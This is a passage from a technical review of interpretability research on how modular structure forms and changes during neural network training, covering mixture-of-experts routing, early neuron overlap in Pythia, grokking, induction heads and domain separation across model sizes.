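Several of these measures level off. The share of functional experts in T5 and Switch Transformer changed little after its early rise, and the early layers of Saini and colleagues' image networks leveled off well before the deep ones. Lu and colleagues normally trained their networks for 150 epochs but stopped measuring after 30, so their curves would not show a later plateau or fall. But in Gu and colleagues' Hebbian networks, the groups were still becoming more distinct near the end of training.

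Modular structure also weakens in some ways during training, mostly in how the modules are organized. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Switch Transformer handles questions about similar words with the same experts. In the lowest mixture-of-experts layer, the correlation between the similarity of two words and the overlap of their experts quickly rose to 0.6 and stayed there. In layers 3, 5 and 11, the correlation peaked at about the time it levelled off in the lowest layer, then fell to zero. The functional experts did not disappear during this decline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the higher layers stopped sorting by word similarity because they had begun to process more abstract meaning.

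The match between OLMoE's routers and their experts also declines during training. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) measured how closely a router's score for an expert follows the strength of that expert's internal response to the same input. Across eleven checkpoints, one version of this correlation was close to its peak at 5,000 steps, and the other peaked at 20,000. Both then declined but were still positive at 1.22 million steps. The match was therefore closest in the first 2% of training, when much of the routing was already in place. A weaker match does not necessarily mean that the experts became less specialized, since they may have developed responses that a simple measure of strength does not capture.

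The clearest late fall in functional modularity occurred in a small bilingual model. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) measured how much information the choice of expert carries about the category of the input. This information rose rapidly, held steady for several epochs, fell in every routed layer after epoch 8, and then leveled off. Over the same period, the model spread its tokens more evenly across the experts. Routing still depended on category at the end, and the reason for the change is unclear.

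None of these results shows the weights themselves becoming less modular. Only Tomoda and colleagues calculated a score from the weights at many checkpoints, and their networks had at most 100 units and were trained with a penalty that pushed them toward modularity. The networks in these studies mostly improved gradually, so a network that generalizes suddenly after a long period of memorization could develop differently. No one seems to have published a curve of the n-cut or Q over a full training run of a large language model, although the checkpoints needed to draw one are public for Pythia and OLMoE.

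## Is the division of tasks present before training begins?

Some tasks share neurons before training, but this doesn't mean that an untrained network has modules. Li and Li found that in a language model with random weights, two closely related grammar tasks shared 15.3% of their most important neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline, although the model could not yet do either task. Much of this overlap is probably because the tests for both tasks use the same few words.

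### Scoring neurons before the model can do anything

Li and Li trained Pythia-410M from scratch twice. At every early step, they used attribution patching to score the neurons in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. They scored the neurons on 14 tasks adapted from Han and colleagues, of which eight test language, four test physical reasoning and two test social reasoning. For each task, they listed the 983 neurons (1% of the model's 98,304) with the highest positive scores.

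The main results come from three tasks that test whether the model can make a noun agree with its determiner, a word such as "this" or "those". The prompt stops just before the noun, and the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms.

| Task | Singular version | Plural version |
|---|---|---|
| Regular nouns | This hat disgusts that boy | This hat disgusts those boys |
| Irregular nouns | Grace noticed that axis | Grace noticed those axes |
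| Nouns after an adjective | All guests had broken this bad dish | All guests had broken these bad dishes |

Attribution patching produces a list of top neurons even when the weights are random. The two versions of a prompt contain different words, so some neurons activate differently, and random weights still connect those neurons to the output. Some neurons will therefore score highest, whether or not they help with the task.

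### Where the early overlap comes from

Li and Li use a baseline of 4.2% instead of the 1% overlap expected for random lists. This baseline is the average overlap between the adjective task and each of the other two after one training step. At step 0, the adjective task shared 2.8–2.9% of its neurons with the others. The 15.3% overlap between the regular and irregular tasks at step 0 is therefore 15 times the random level, 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline, or more than five times the adjective task's overlap.

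The location of the neurons supports a baseline of about 4% for the overlap expected by chance. The regular and irregular tasks each have around 40% of their listed neurons in the first layer, which has only 4,096 neurons. Two random selections of 393 neurons from that layer would share about 38 (393²/4,096). The remaining 590 on each list would add about four if they were spread evenly over the other layers. The total would be 42 shared neurons, or 4.2% of the list, compared with the actual 150.

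In the adjective task, every first-layer neuron scored zero, probably because of Pythia's design. The attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer work in parallel, so the first layer's neurons receive information only from the current token. Li and Li scored neurons at the last token of the prompt. In the adjective task, this token is the adjective, which is the same in both versions of the prompt, so the first layer's neurons respond identically to both. In the other two tasks, the last token is the determiner, which differs between versions.

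This would also explain much of the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks. Both tasks give the first layer the same contrasts, such as "that" and "those", so a neuron that responds very differently to these words can score highly on both. Suppose only 1,500 first-layer neurons respond differently enough to make a list. Two unrelated selections of 393 of these would share about 103 neurons, or 10% of the full list, without any learning. The lists still differ because the scores also depend on the possible answers. In artificial test sentences, changing the answer word replaced about 85% of a task's list.

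Li and Li do not settle on a cause, partly because one experiment is hard to explain. When they inserted a random word or a punctuation mark between the determiner and the noun, the number of first-layer neurons on the list fell only from 428 to about 410. If the inserted token was the same in both versions of the prompt, the number should have fallen to zero, so the explanation based on Pythia's design may be incomplete.

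### Why studies of trained models need an untrained copy

Random weights can preserve much of the structure in a network's input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this by predicting the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations when it reads their names. The vectors that represent the words before the first layer explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. After those vectors passed through layers with random weights, the activations still explained about 38%. The word vectors were trained in this experiment, but even in a fully random network the same word always starts with the same vector.

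A better-than-chance result therefore doesn't by itself show that training created a structure. The same paper trained simple classifiers on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The paper recommends running the full analysis on randomized copies, much as Filan and colleagues did for the n-cut. Twenty copies can be enough for a p-value below 0.05.

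Every study that reports overlap in a trained model should therefore repeat the measurement on untrained copies, using the same prompts, ranking method and list length. Comparing model sizes requires untrained copies at every size, because the untrained score may also change with size. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such a change with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that are mostly inactive. They scored how well a short description of each feature predicted when it was active. Trained models scored clearly higher than random ones at 70 million parameters, but the gap was narrower at 6.9 billion.

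The results also depend on the type of random copy. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, random copies whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained model's were closer to the trained model than its actual starting point was.

Subtracting the untrained overlap from the trained overlap does not isolate the effect of learning, because training can strengthen or weaken the effect of shared wording. Researchers could also vary the tests, such as by using two agreement tasks with no determiners in common. If the overlap in the trained model remains when the tasks share no determiners, shared words are a less likely explanation.

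Han and colleagues did not test an untrained copy, but they checked whether similar wording could explain their results by grouping the tasks according to the text of the prompts. Groups based on shared neurons matched their four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best text-based measure. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the text measures compare whole prompts, while attribution patching depends on the few words that change and on the possible answers. Two tasks can test the same contrast with quite different sentences.

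The ablations mainly reduced accuracy on tasks in the same domain. This result is harder to attribute to overlap that existed before training, because an untrained model has no accuracy to lose. Testing an untrained copy would help show how much of the overlap between the lists came from training.

In some tests, overlap before training is no higher than chance. Zhang and colleagues found about 1% overlap in untrained copies of T5 and Switch Transformer, the level expected by chance for lists of the top 1% of neurons, even between questions of the same type. Overlap was much higher after training. They did not rank neurons by attribution, and many of their questions concern different words, which may be why they found no extra overlap before training.

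### Two jumps in the first 80 steps

In Li and Li's models, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks stayed at 13–16% for the first 17 training steps. In one run, it rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19, then moved between 24% and 44% before rising by 15.4 points at step 80 to more than 50%. In the other run, the jumps came at steps 23 to 25 and around step 75. By step 85, the model had been trained on about 180 million tokens, or 0.06% of the usual number for a Pythia model.

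The overall rise is clear, but how sudden it was is less certain. Measurements on odd and even steps came from two alternating "slots", which Li and Li say creates a false two-step rhythm, and they did not remove this effect before calculating the size of the jumps. Later in the same run, the overlap fell by 15.1 points and recovered by 14.9 between steps 114 and 116. This unexplained dip was almost as large as the biggest jump, so a large change in one step does not necessarily mark a lasting reorganization.

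The learning rate also rose throughout this period. Li and Li argue that it does not explain the second jump, because it grew 3.3-fold between the two jumps, while the second jump was only 2.4 times as large as the first. They did not test this by training a model with a different learning rate schedule.

The set of neurons that the two tasks shared kept changing. In one run, 2,303 neurons were shared at some point in the first 85 steps. There were 405 shared neurons at step 24 and 518 at step 80, but only 165 were shared at both steps. Another 1,124 joined or left the shared set at least three times. Li and Li call the 165 a stable core and report that it made up at least 90% of the shared set from step 24 onward, apart from a dip. By their own counts, it made up 41% at step 24 and 32% at step 80.

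For each of the three tasks, only 9.5% to 21.8% of the neurons on its list at step 85 had been on that list at step 1. Li and Li nevertheless argue that training amplified tendencies that were already present, because 79% of the final neurons in one run and 53–64% in the other had a positive score at step 1. About half of all neurons should have a positive score by chance, so the evidence from the second run is weak.

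### Did overlap rise only where the model was learning?

Li and Li found that overlap moved away from its baseline only in language, the domain the model was learning. They also estimated how much each neuron's activity reduced the error on each task. The total reduction grew from 0.29 to 1.77 for language but stayed within 0.05 of zero for physical and social reasoning.

For physical reasoning, the baseline was the overlap with tasks from other domains rather than 4.2%. The physical tasks shared about as many neurons with those tasks as with each other, and the ratio of the two overlaps stayed between 0.8 and 1.25 in 81 of 85 steps. At steps 19 to 23, however, the tasks on elasticity and buoyancy briefly shared 40–50% of their neurons, even though the model was not learning physical reasoning. Overlap can therefore rise sharply without learning.

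Overlap between domains increased too. The table shows the Jaccard index early and late in the period that Li and Li studied.

| Comparison | Early | Late | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular nouns | 0.075 | 0.37 | 4.9-fold |
| Grammar and physical reasoning | 0.060 | 0.178 | 3.0-fold |
| Grammar and social reasoning | 0.018 | 0.064 | 3.5-fold |
| Physical and social reasoning | 0.029 | 0.086 | 2.9-fold |

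The two noun tasks became more alike faster than the domains did, but the domains also became more alike, possibly because a few neurons became important for many kinds of text. These early steps are therefore weak evidence that separate modules were forming. The link with learning is also based on only one learned domain, although Li and Li expect physical reasoning to follow in models with more than about 1.4 billion parameters.

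### Interference or accident?

Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because they prevent interference. To predict the next word in a detective novel, a model may have to parse a sentence, infer a motive and work out a bullet's path at the same time. Separate neurons would keep these computations from disrupting each other and allow training to improve one ability without damaging another.

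Li and Li conclude that interference cannot be the origin of the division, because some overlap exists before learning. This shows that avoiding interference did not cause the starting overlap, but it is weak evidence about finished models. The overlap at step 0 is between two tasks in the same domain, whereas the interference account explains why different abilities are kept apart. In these runs, the models hardly learned two of the three domains, so language learning had little to interfere with.

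Direct signs of conflict between the tasks were inconsistent. In one run, while the set of shared neurons was growing, the tasks' gradients agreed less on those neurons than on random ones, then agreed more after the set shrank. In the other run, agreement dropped at most half as far and was never significantly lower than on random neurons.

The regular and irregular tasks also showed little sign of taking resources from the adjective task. Their shared neurons received 2.25 to 2.73 times as much gradient as the adjective task's neurons. But the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, rescales the gradients, and the weights of both groups of neurons changed by similar amounts.

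The other account is historical accident, in which random events early in training decide which tasks share neurons. Accident alone should produce different pairings in different runs, but the regular and irregular tasks had the highest overlap of the three noun pairs in both runs. Their overlap at step 1 was also almost identical, at 14.0% and 14.2%. The timing of the jumps and the identity of the neurons did vary between runs, so Li and Li use accident to explain only those details.

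The data don't fully support even that conclusion. Both runs used the same training text in the same order, so we can't tell whether a different order would change the division. If shared words produce the initial overlap, it should recur with any random weights, and we couldn't infer from its consistency whether the division in a fully trained model would also recur.

### How far two short runs can go

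The longest record covers 165 training steps of one model, or about 350 million tokens. The detailed results come from a single grammatical construction. Li and Li have designed 22 tasks to test other constructions but have not run them yet. The two training runs used different numerical precision, and Li and Li could not confirm that the random seed, learning-rate schedule and batches were the same. They therefore cannot explain why signs of conflict were stronger in one run.

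The records are also incomplete. Li and Li disclose that the project folder is missing two sets of audit files cited in their internal reports, as well as one run's full tables, which they have not yet copied from the training server. They also did not archive the statistical significance of that run's second jump.

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia collection, bringing the total to ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, with different data orders. Applying the same tests to these models and their untrained copies would show whether the same tasks overlap regardless of seed and data order, and whether the overlap at initialization changes with model size.

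## Does modularity jump when a network groks?

Nobody seems to have plotted the n-cut or Q of a network while it groks, so there is no direct answer. Grokking is a delayed move from memorizing the training data to generalizing to new data. In several small networks, the number of neurons that matter drops sharply as they grok, but a network with fewer working neurons doesn't necessarily divide into more separate parts.

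### A standard run

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, which is addition with remainders and is unrelated to network modularity. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

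The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps offsetting the shrinkage.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the angles for a and b and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

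cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One frequency isn't enough to pick out the answer reliably. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998, but at k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues tracked these five frequencies through training with two tests. One removed the frequencies from the network's output to measure how much the network relied on them for the training questions, and the other removed everything else to measure how well they worked alone. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its training data without using the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its error on new pairs hardly changed. That error fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and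 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. The structure that generalizes therefore formed gradually, before the jump in test accuracy.

### Why the generalizing circuit wins

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why weight decay favors the circuit that generalizes over the one that memorizes. Training rewards confident answers, which usually take larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit that reaches the same confidence with smaller weights is more efficient and gradually replaces the other. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows because the network has to store each new example, whereas the rule for addition stays the same.

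One test used networks that could only memorize because their training labels were random. These networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence on larger datasets, while networks that relied almost entirely on the generalizing circuit did not.

The theory also predicts that a network will lose its ability to generalize if it continues training on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues observed this "ungrokking", which set in sharply below a certain dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Near that size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Of 200 runs with slightly more data, at least six ended with partial generalization, one with a test accuracy of 83%.

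This suggests that functional separability could peak in the middle of grokking. While the memorizing and generalizing circuits coexist, an experimenter could in principle remove one and keep the other, but after the cleanup only the generalizing circuit is left. Nanda and colleagues' two tests separate the circuits only in the network's output, so we can't tell whether they also use different neurons.

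Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports grokking without weight decay in a network trained on handwritten digits, even though the weights grew. When training continued for much longer than usual, networks that had grokked stopped generalizing but still fit the training data perfectly. A modularity score taken at the end of training could therefore depend on when the researchers stopped.

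The delay is also avoidable. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Do You Grok?* that starting with smaller weights can eliminate the gap between training and test accuracy on modular addition. Yildirim (2026) removed it in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* by forcing a transformer's internal vectors to have a fixed length. Training and test accuracy then rose together on modular addition and multiplication, and the networks still used frequencies. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects, networks with the same constraint memorized the training data but did not generalize in the time allowed. Since the same kind of circuit can form with or without a delay, a jump in test accuracy is a poor guide to when a network's structure changed.

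### A few neurons take over

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) shows the clearest structural change. Its networks received 40 values, each +1 or −1, and had to find the product of three of them without being told which three. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained with weight decay on 1,000 examples.

Merrill and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their incoming weights, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that made the same predictions as the full network. When the networks grokked, this set shrank by orders of magnitude, ending at six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three values its own neuron. Six or four neurons can also solve the task, but no run reached the four-neuron solution.

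Merrill and colleagues then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until shortly before the transition, their weights were about as large as those of the other neurons. They then grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights slowly decayed. At the transition, the surviving neurons alone began to reproduce the full network's predictions, and the rest of the network became worse at doing so. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one.

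The dense subnetwork does more than memorize, at least in some tasks. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer did better than chance on new pairs before it grokked, apparently because it had learned that a + b equals b + a.

### One surviving part is not several modules

After the transition, the parity network has one working part, in which all the surviving neurons connect to the same three inputs and the same output. If those connections have equal weights, no division of the surviving network has a Q above 0, and the lowest n-cut for two groups is 1. The eight-neuron graph with no groups has the same scores.

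The scores for the whole network could improve anyway. Suppose all 1,000 neurons start with equally strong connections to the 40 inputs and the output. The lowest n-cut for two groups is then about 1, and the best Q is 0. Suppose that after grokking, eight neurons have connections of weight 1 to the three relevant inputs and the output, and every other connection has weight 0.001. Separating those neurons, inputs and output from everything else gives an n-cut of 0.12 and a Q of 0.44. This looks like a jump in modularity even though the second "module" consists of nearly dead neurons and irrelevant inputs.

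In this example, shuffling the weights within each layer usually leaves the output strongly connected to eight neurons that have no other strong connections. Splitting off the output with these eight neurons gives an n-cut of 0.09, so a typical shuffled copy is easier to divide than the network that grokked. Similarly, weight penalties often made shuffled copies more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' image networks.

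Such a baseline would be practical to compute. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) already shuffles each layer's weights at several stages of grokking, though it does so to detect overfitting. Repeating the shuffle made little difference to its results.

### Neurons that fall silent

Hutchison and Yevick (2025) found in *Grokking in the Ising Model* that a deeper network also becomes sparser as it groks. The Ising model is a simple model of magnetism in which each point on a grid has a spin that points up or down. They generated 4,000 grids of 8 × 8 spins and trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 neurons to sort them into four ranges of energy. They used weight decay and started with weights seven times as large as usual, which makes grokking more likely.

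Test accuracy was about 55% while the network was overfitting, then rose to about 83%. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero, especially in the deeper layers. The structure changed little after that. Hutchison and Yevick interpret the transition as a connected network turning into a group of sparse subnetworks. They did not test whether these subnetworks are separate, either by measuring how modular the wiring is or by checking what each subnetwork does.

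Another of their experiments shows that a network can generalize without this sparsification. In a wider version of the network, a dropout rate of only 4% sped up generalization and suppressed grokking, while the number of important neurons stayed roughly constant. The sparsification may therefore come from training with large starting weights and weight decay, rather than from learning to generalize.

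### Neurons that work together

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured how neurons share information instead of how many are active. Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information and synergistic if they carry information together that none of them carries alone. The balance between the two for n variables is the O-information:

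Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in bits. A positive Ω means redundancy, and a negative Ω means synergy. For three copies of the same random bit, Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. For two independent random bits and a third that shows whether they differ, Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They grouped the neurons into ten clusters by similarity and searched all combinations of clusters for the most synergistic and the most redundant. With weak weight decay, synergy rose early, fell, rose again and then declined as test accuracy improved. With stronger weight decay, it rose to a single higher peak, then declined. Runs that never grokked mostly lacked the early peak, but Clauw and colleagues caution that the link needs testing on more models.

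Synergy shows that some neurons have to be read together, but those neurons may be just as closely tied to the rest of the network, so synergy doesn't measure modularity. For the networks with the single peak, Clauw and colleagues trained the synergistic subnetwork and the remaining neurons separately, and the difference in performance was not very large. They suggest that better clustering methods, such as spectral clustering, might identify the subnetworks more accurately.

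### The closest thing to a modularity curve

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, came closest to tracking the structure of the weight graph during grokking. They took a network that had grokked, kept the 40% of connections with the largest weights, and reset those weights to their starting values. When they retrained this reduced network, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Reduced networks made from a network before it grokked did not generalize fully.

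The controls make it unlikely that small weights or sparsity alone caused the difference. A full network whose starting weights had the same overall size did not generalize faster, and neither did equally sparse networks produced by other pruning methods, so it evidently mattered which connections remained. The set of largest weights also changed rapidly as the network moved from memorizing to generalizing.

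Minegishi and colleagues also report that as generalization improved, the average path between nodes in the graph became longer and the clustering coefficient fell. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbors of a node are also linked to each other, not how well the graph divides into groups. For example, the trees that Bagrow studied have a clustering coefficient of zero because they contain no loops, yet they can have a Q of 0.91. So we can't tell from these changes whether the n-cut or Q rose or fell.

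### Several parts, seen in the right basis

Nanda and colleagues' fully trained network is a better candidate for having several modules. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each mostly follow one of five frequencies, so they form five groups. The group for frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons, and its effect on the output consists almost entirely of waves at that frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the error.

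These groups could easily fail to show up in an ordinary weight graph. Each neuron affects nearly all of the 113 possible answers, with weights that rise and fall like a wave, so all five groups connect to the same output nodes. If the output nodes were frequencies instead of answers (a change of basis), each group would connect almost only to its own frequency. Five such groups with equal total weight would have a Q close to 0.8.

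The groups are still not functional modules in the sense of separate abilities, because they all contribute to the same answer. Nanda and colleagues sorted the neurons only in the finished network, so we don't know when the groups became distinct.

### The apparent timing depends on the basis

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, shows that the choice of basis can also affect how early structure seems to appear. Twenty networks for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113 learned to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by that prime. Sivasankar averaged each neuron's activation over all questions with the same answer, found the frequency that best described those averages, and measured how many neurons shared the same frequency.

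The frequency depends on the order in which the answers are listed. Multiplication has a natural order, called discrete-logarithm order. For the prime 59, it can begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 5, where each number is double the previous one, minus 59 if that exceeds 59. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their positions in the list. Sivasankar compared this order with the usual order (1, 2, 3 and so on) and with random orders on the same activations.

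The table shows when agreement reached 0.5 and stayed there for at least 500 steps, on a scale from about 0 for chance to 1. Times are counted from the step where the network generalized and include only networks that reached the threshold in that order.

| Prime | Networks where discrete-log order was first | Discrete-log order | Usual order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 of 20 | 1,960 steps before | 2,311 steps after | 2,929 steps after |
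| 97 | 19 of 20 | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after | 1,143 steps after |
| 113 | 20 of 20 | 405 steps before | 2,306 steps after | 2,300 steps after |

A researcher using discrete-log order would usually conclude that structure formed before generalization, while one using either of the other orders would conclude that it formed afterwards. Part of this difference arises because all three orders share the same threshold, and even untrained networks score higher in discrete-log order. But when Sivasankar required the same increase above the untrained level in each order, the score in discrete-log order still reached it first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime.

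The result did not carry over fully to other tasks. On this stricter test, the task's own basis had no clear advantage when the task was to combine the rotations and reflections of a 16-sided polygon. When structure appeared was also only weakly related to when a network generalized, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.18. Even when structure consistently appears before generalization, this is weak evidence that it causes grokking, since memorization also came before generalization in all 179 networks that grokked.

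Sivasankar's score is highest when all neurons share a single frequency, so it does not measure modularity and in one respect runs opposite to it. An idealized version of Nanda and colleagues' network, with five equal groups of neurons at different frequencies, would score only about 0.19 and never reach the threshold.

### Sudden changes in language models

The best-known transition in language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains A followed by B and later A again, they help the model predict B. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that in small models, induction heads form during a short period of training, as the loss shows a visible bump and the model suddenly gets better at using earlier text.

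In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) divided the training of a small two-layer language model into stages by tracking the geometry of the loss around the current weights. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and only later formed the attention heads needed for induction. These stages describe what the model learns and how its loss behaves, so a new stage doesn't necessarily mean the network has become more modular.

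In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu counted an attention head as an induction head if it gave at least 50 times as much attention to the token it should copy as to other positions. Xu also counted attention sinks, heads that attend mainly to the first token whatever the text.

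| Model | Tokens when at least three induction heads were present | Tokens when half of all heads were attention sinks | Jaccard overlap of the first and final induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 300 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion | 0.29 |

In all three models, induction heads were present within the first 2% or so of training, long before half of the heads had become attention sinks. In Pythia, induction heads appeared later than the jumps in task overlap that Li and Li found within the first 0.2 billion tokens in a smaller Pythia model. A network can therefore go through several transitions at different times, and a single modularity curve might show only some of them.

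How sudden a change looks also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. In OLMo, the share of attention sinks jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighboring checkpoints, but these were 147 billion tokens apart. The share rose more gradually in OLMoE, which had similar training data. In Xu's main series of Pythia checkpoints, the strongest induction head went from a weak preference for the correct token at 1.1 billion tokens to a very strong one at 6.3 billion. In a separate measurement at about 2.1 billion tokens, at least one head already had a strong preference.

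The set of heads responsible for induction kept changing after the ability appeared. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had lost the pattern completely by the end of training, while other heads had developed it. Attention sinks, by contrast, almost never reverted. A researcher who identified induction heads early in training would find most of the final ones, but also some that later lose the pattern.

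Heads that stopped being induction heads sometimes still contributed to induction. Pythia's had become attention sinks, and removing them at the end of training had no effect on induction. But one of OLMoE's had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in induction. Removing it lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss for a model that scored only about 4–5%. Removing a third kind of head, which had attended to repeated tokens throughout training and never counted as an induction head, did similar damage. The module for induction therefore includes more than the heads classified as induction heads. Xu measured only induction in these tests, so they don't show whether removing the same heads would harm other abilities.

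## Do larger language models keep their abilities more separate?

Among models that can do the test tasks, larger ones do not seem to keep their abilities more separate. Six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters all used largely different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and the degree of separation showed no trend with size. GPT-2 is far smaller and shows only part of this division, but it also fails most of the reasoning tasks. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the trend depends on how separation is measured.

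### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues chose tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

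A model gets a pair of problems right only if it chooses the correct answer to both versions, so random guessing would score 25%. The six models averaged roughly 80–85% in each domain.

Two tasks' lists of the top 0.1% of neurons had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. The lists therefore shared about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. Random lists would share only 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance predicts. Some of this overlap could predate training.

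Disabling a task's top neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points within the task's domain and 2.5 points outside it, but the losses varied widely between domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
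| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, so it dominates the overall averages. Several of its tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain had equal weight, the within-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

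Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Disabling language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and disabling the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of damage was not statistically significant.

The size of the damage also depends on how researchers disable the neurons. Han and colleagues swapped in activations from the other version of the problem, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this lowered performance within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while replacing activations with their average lowered it by only 8.0. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. Damage was still larger within a domain than outside it, but swapping activations overstates how much the model loses when those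 neurons stop carrying information.

### No trend among the six large models

The supplement to Han and colleagues' paper gives separate results for each model. Each ratio in the table is the value within domains divided by the value across domains, so a higher ratio means more separation.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap within / across domains | Overlap ratio | Accuracy lost within / across domains (points) | Damage ratio |
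|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 | 11.1% / 3.2% | 3.5 | 23.5 / 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 12.4% / 2.6% | 4.8 | 24.0 / 2.1 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 32 | 13.9% / 2.3% | 5.9 | 26.4 / 2.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 11.7% / 3.3% | 3.5 | 18.2 / 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 14.2% / 3.5% | 4.1 | 25.8 / 2.3 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 123 | 12.5% / 2.9% | 4.3 | 23.1 / 2.7 | 8.5 |

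The rank correlation between parameter count and either ratio is below 0.1, which gives no sign of a trend, but a sample of six models could easily miss a moderate one.

Two model families appear twice, and the overlap ratio changed in opposite directions with size in each. The ratio fell from 4.8 in the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 4.1 in the larger one, while overlap increased both within and across domains. The ratio rose from 3.5 in Mistral-Small to 4.3 in Mistral-Large. The Qwen pair is the better comparison because both models belong to the same generation, whereas Mistral-Small came out six months after Mistral-Large.

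Mistral-Large has five times as many parameters as Mistral-Small but only 1.9 times as many MLP neurons (2.5 million compared with 1.3 million). If separation depends on the number of available neurons, comparing these models is a weak test of whether larger models keep their abilities more separate.

The models were not all tested on the same tasks either, because for each model, Han and colleagues left out any task on which it scored below 60%. Qwen2.5-72B passed all 46 tasks, while OLMo-2-32B passed 35 and had the highest ratios. OLMo's lead might therefore be partly due to its different set of tasks.

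### What GPT-2 can and cannot show

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the six main models are about 200 to 1,000 times larger. It got 77% of the language pairs right, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem.

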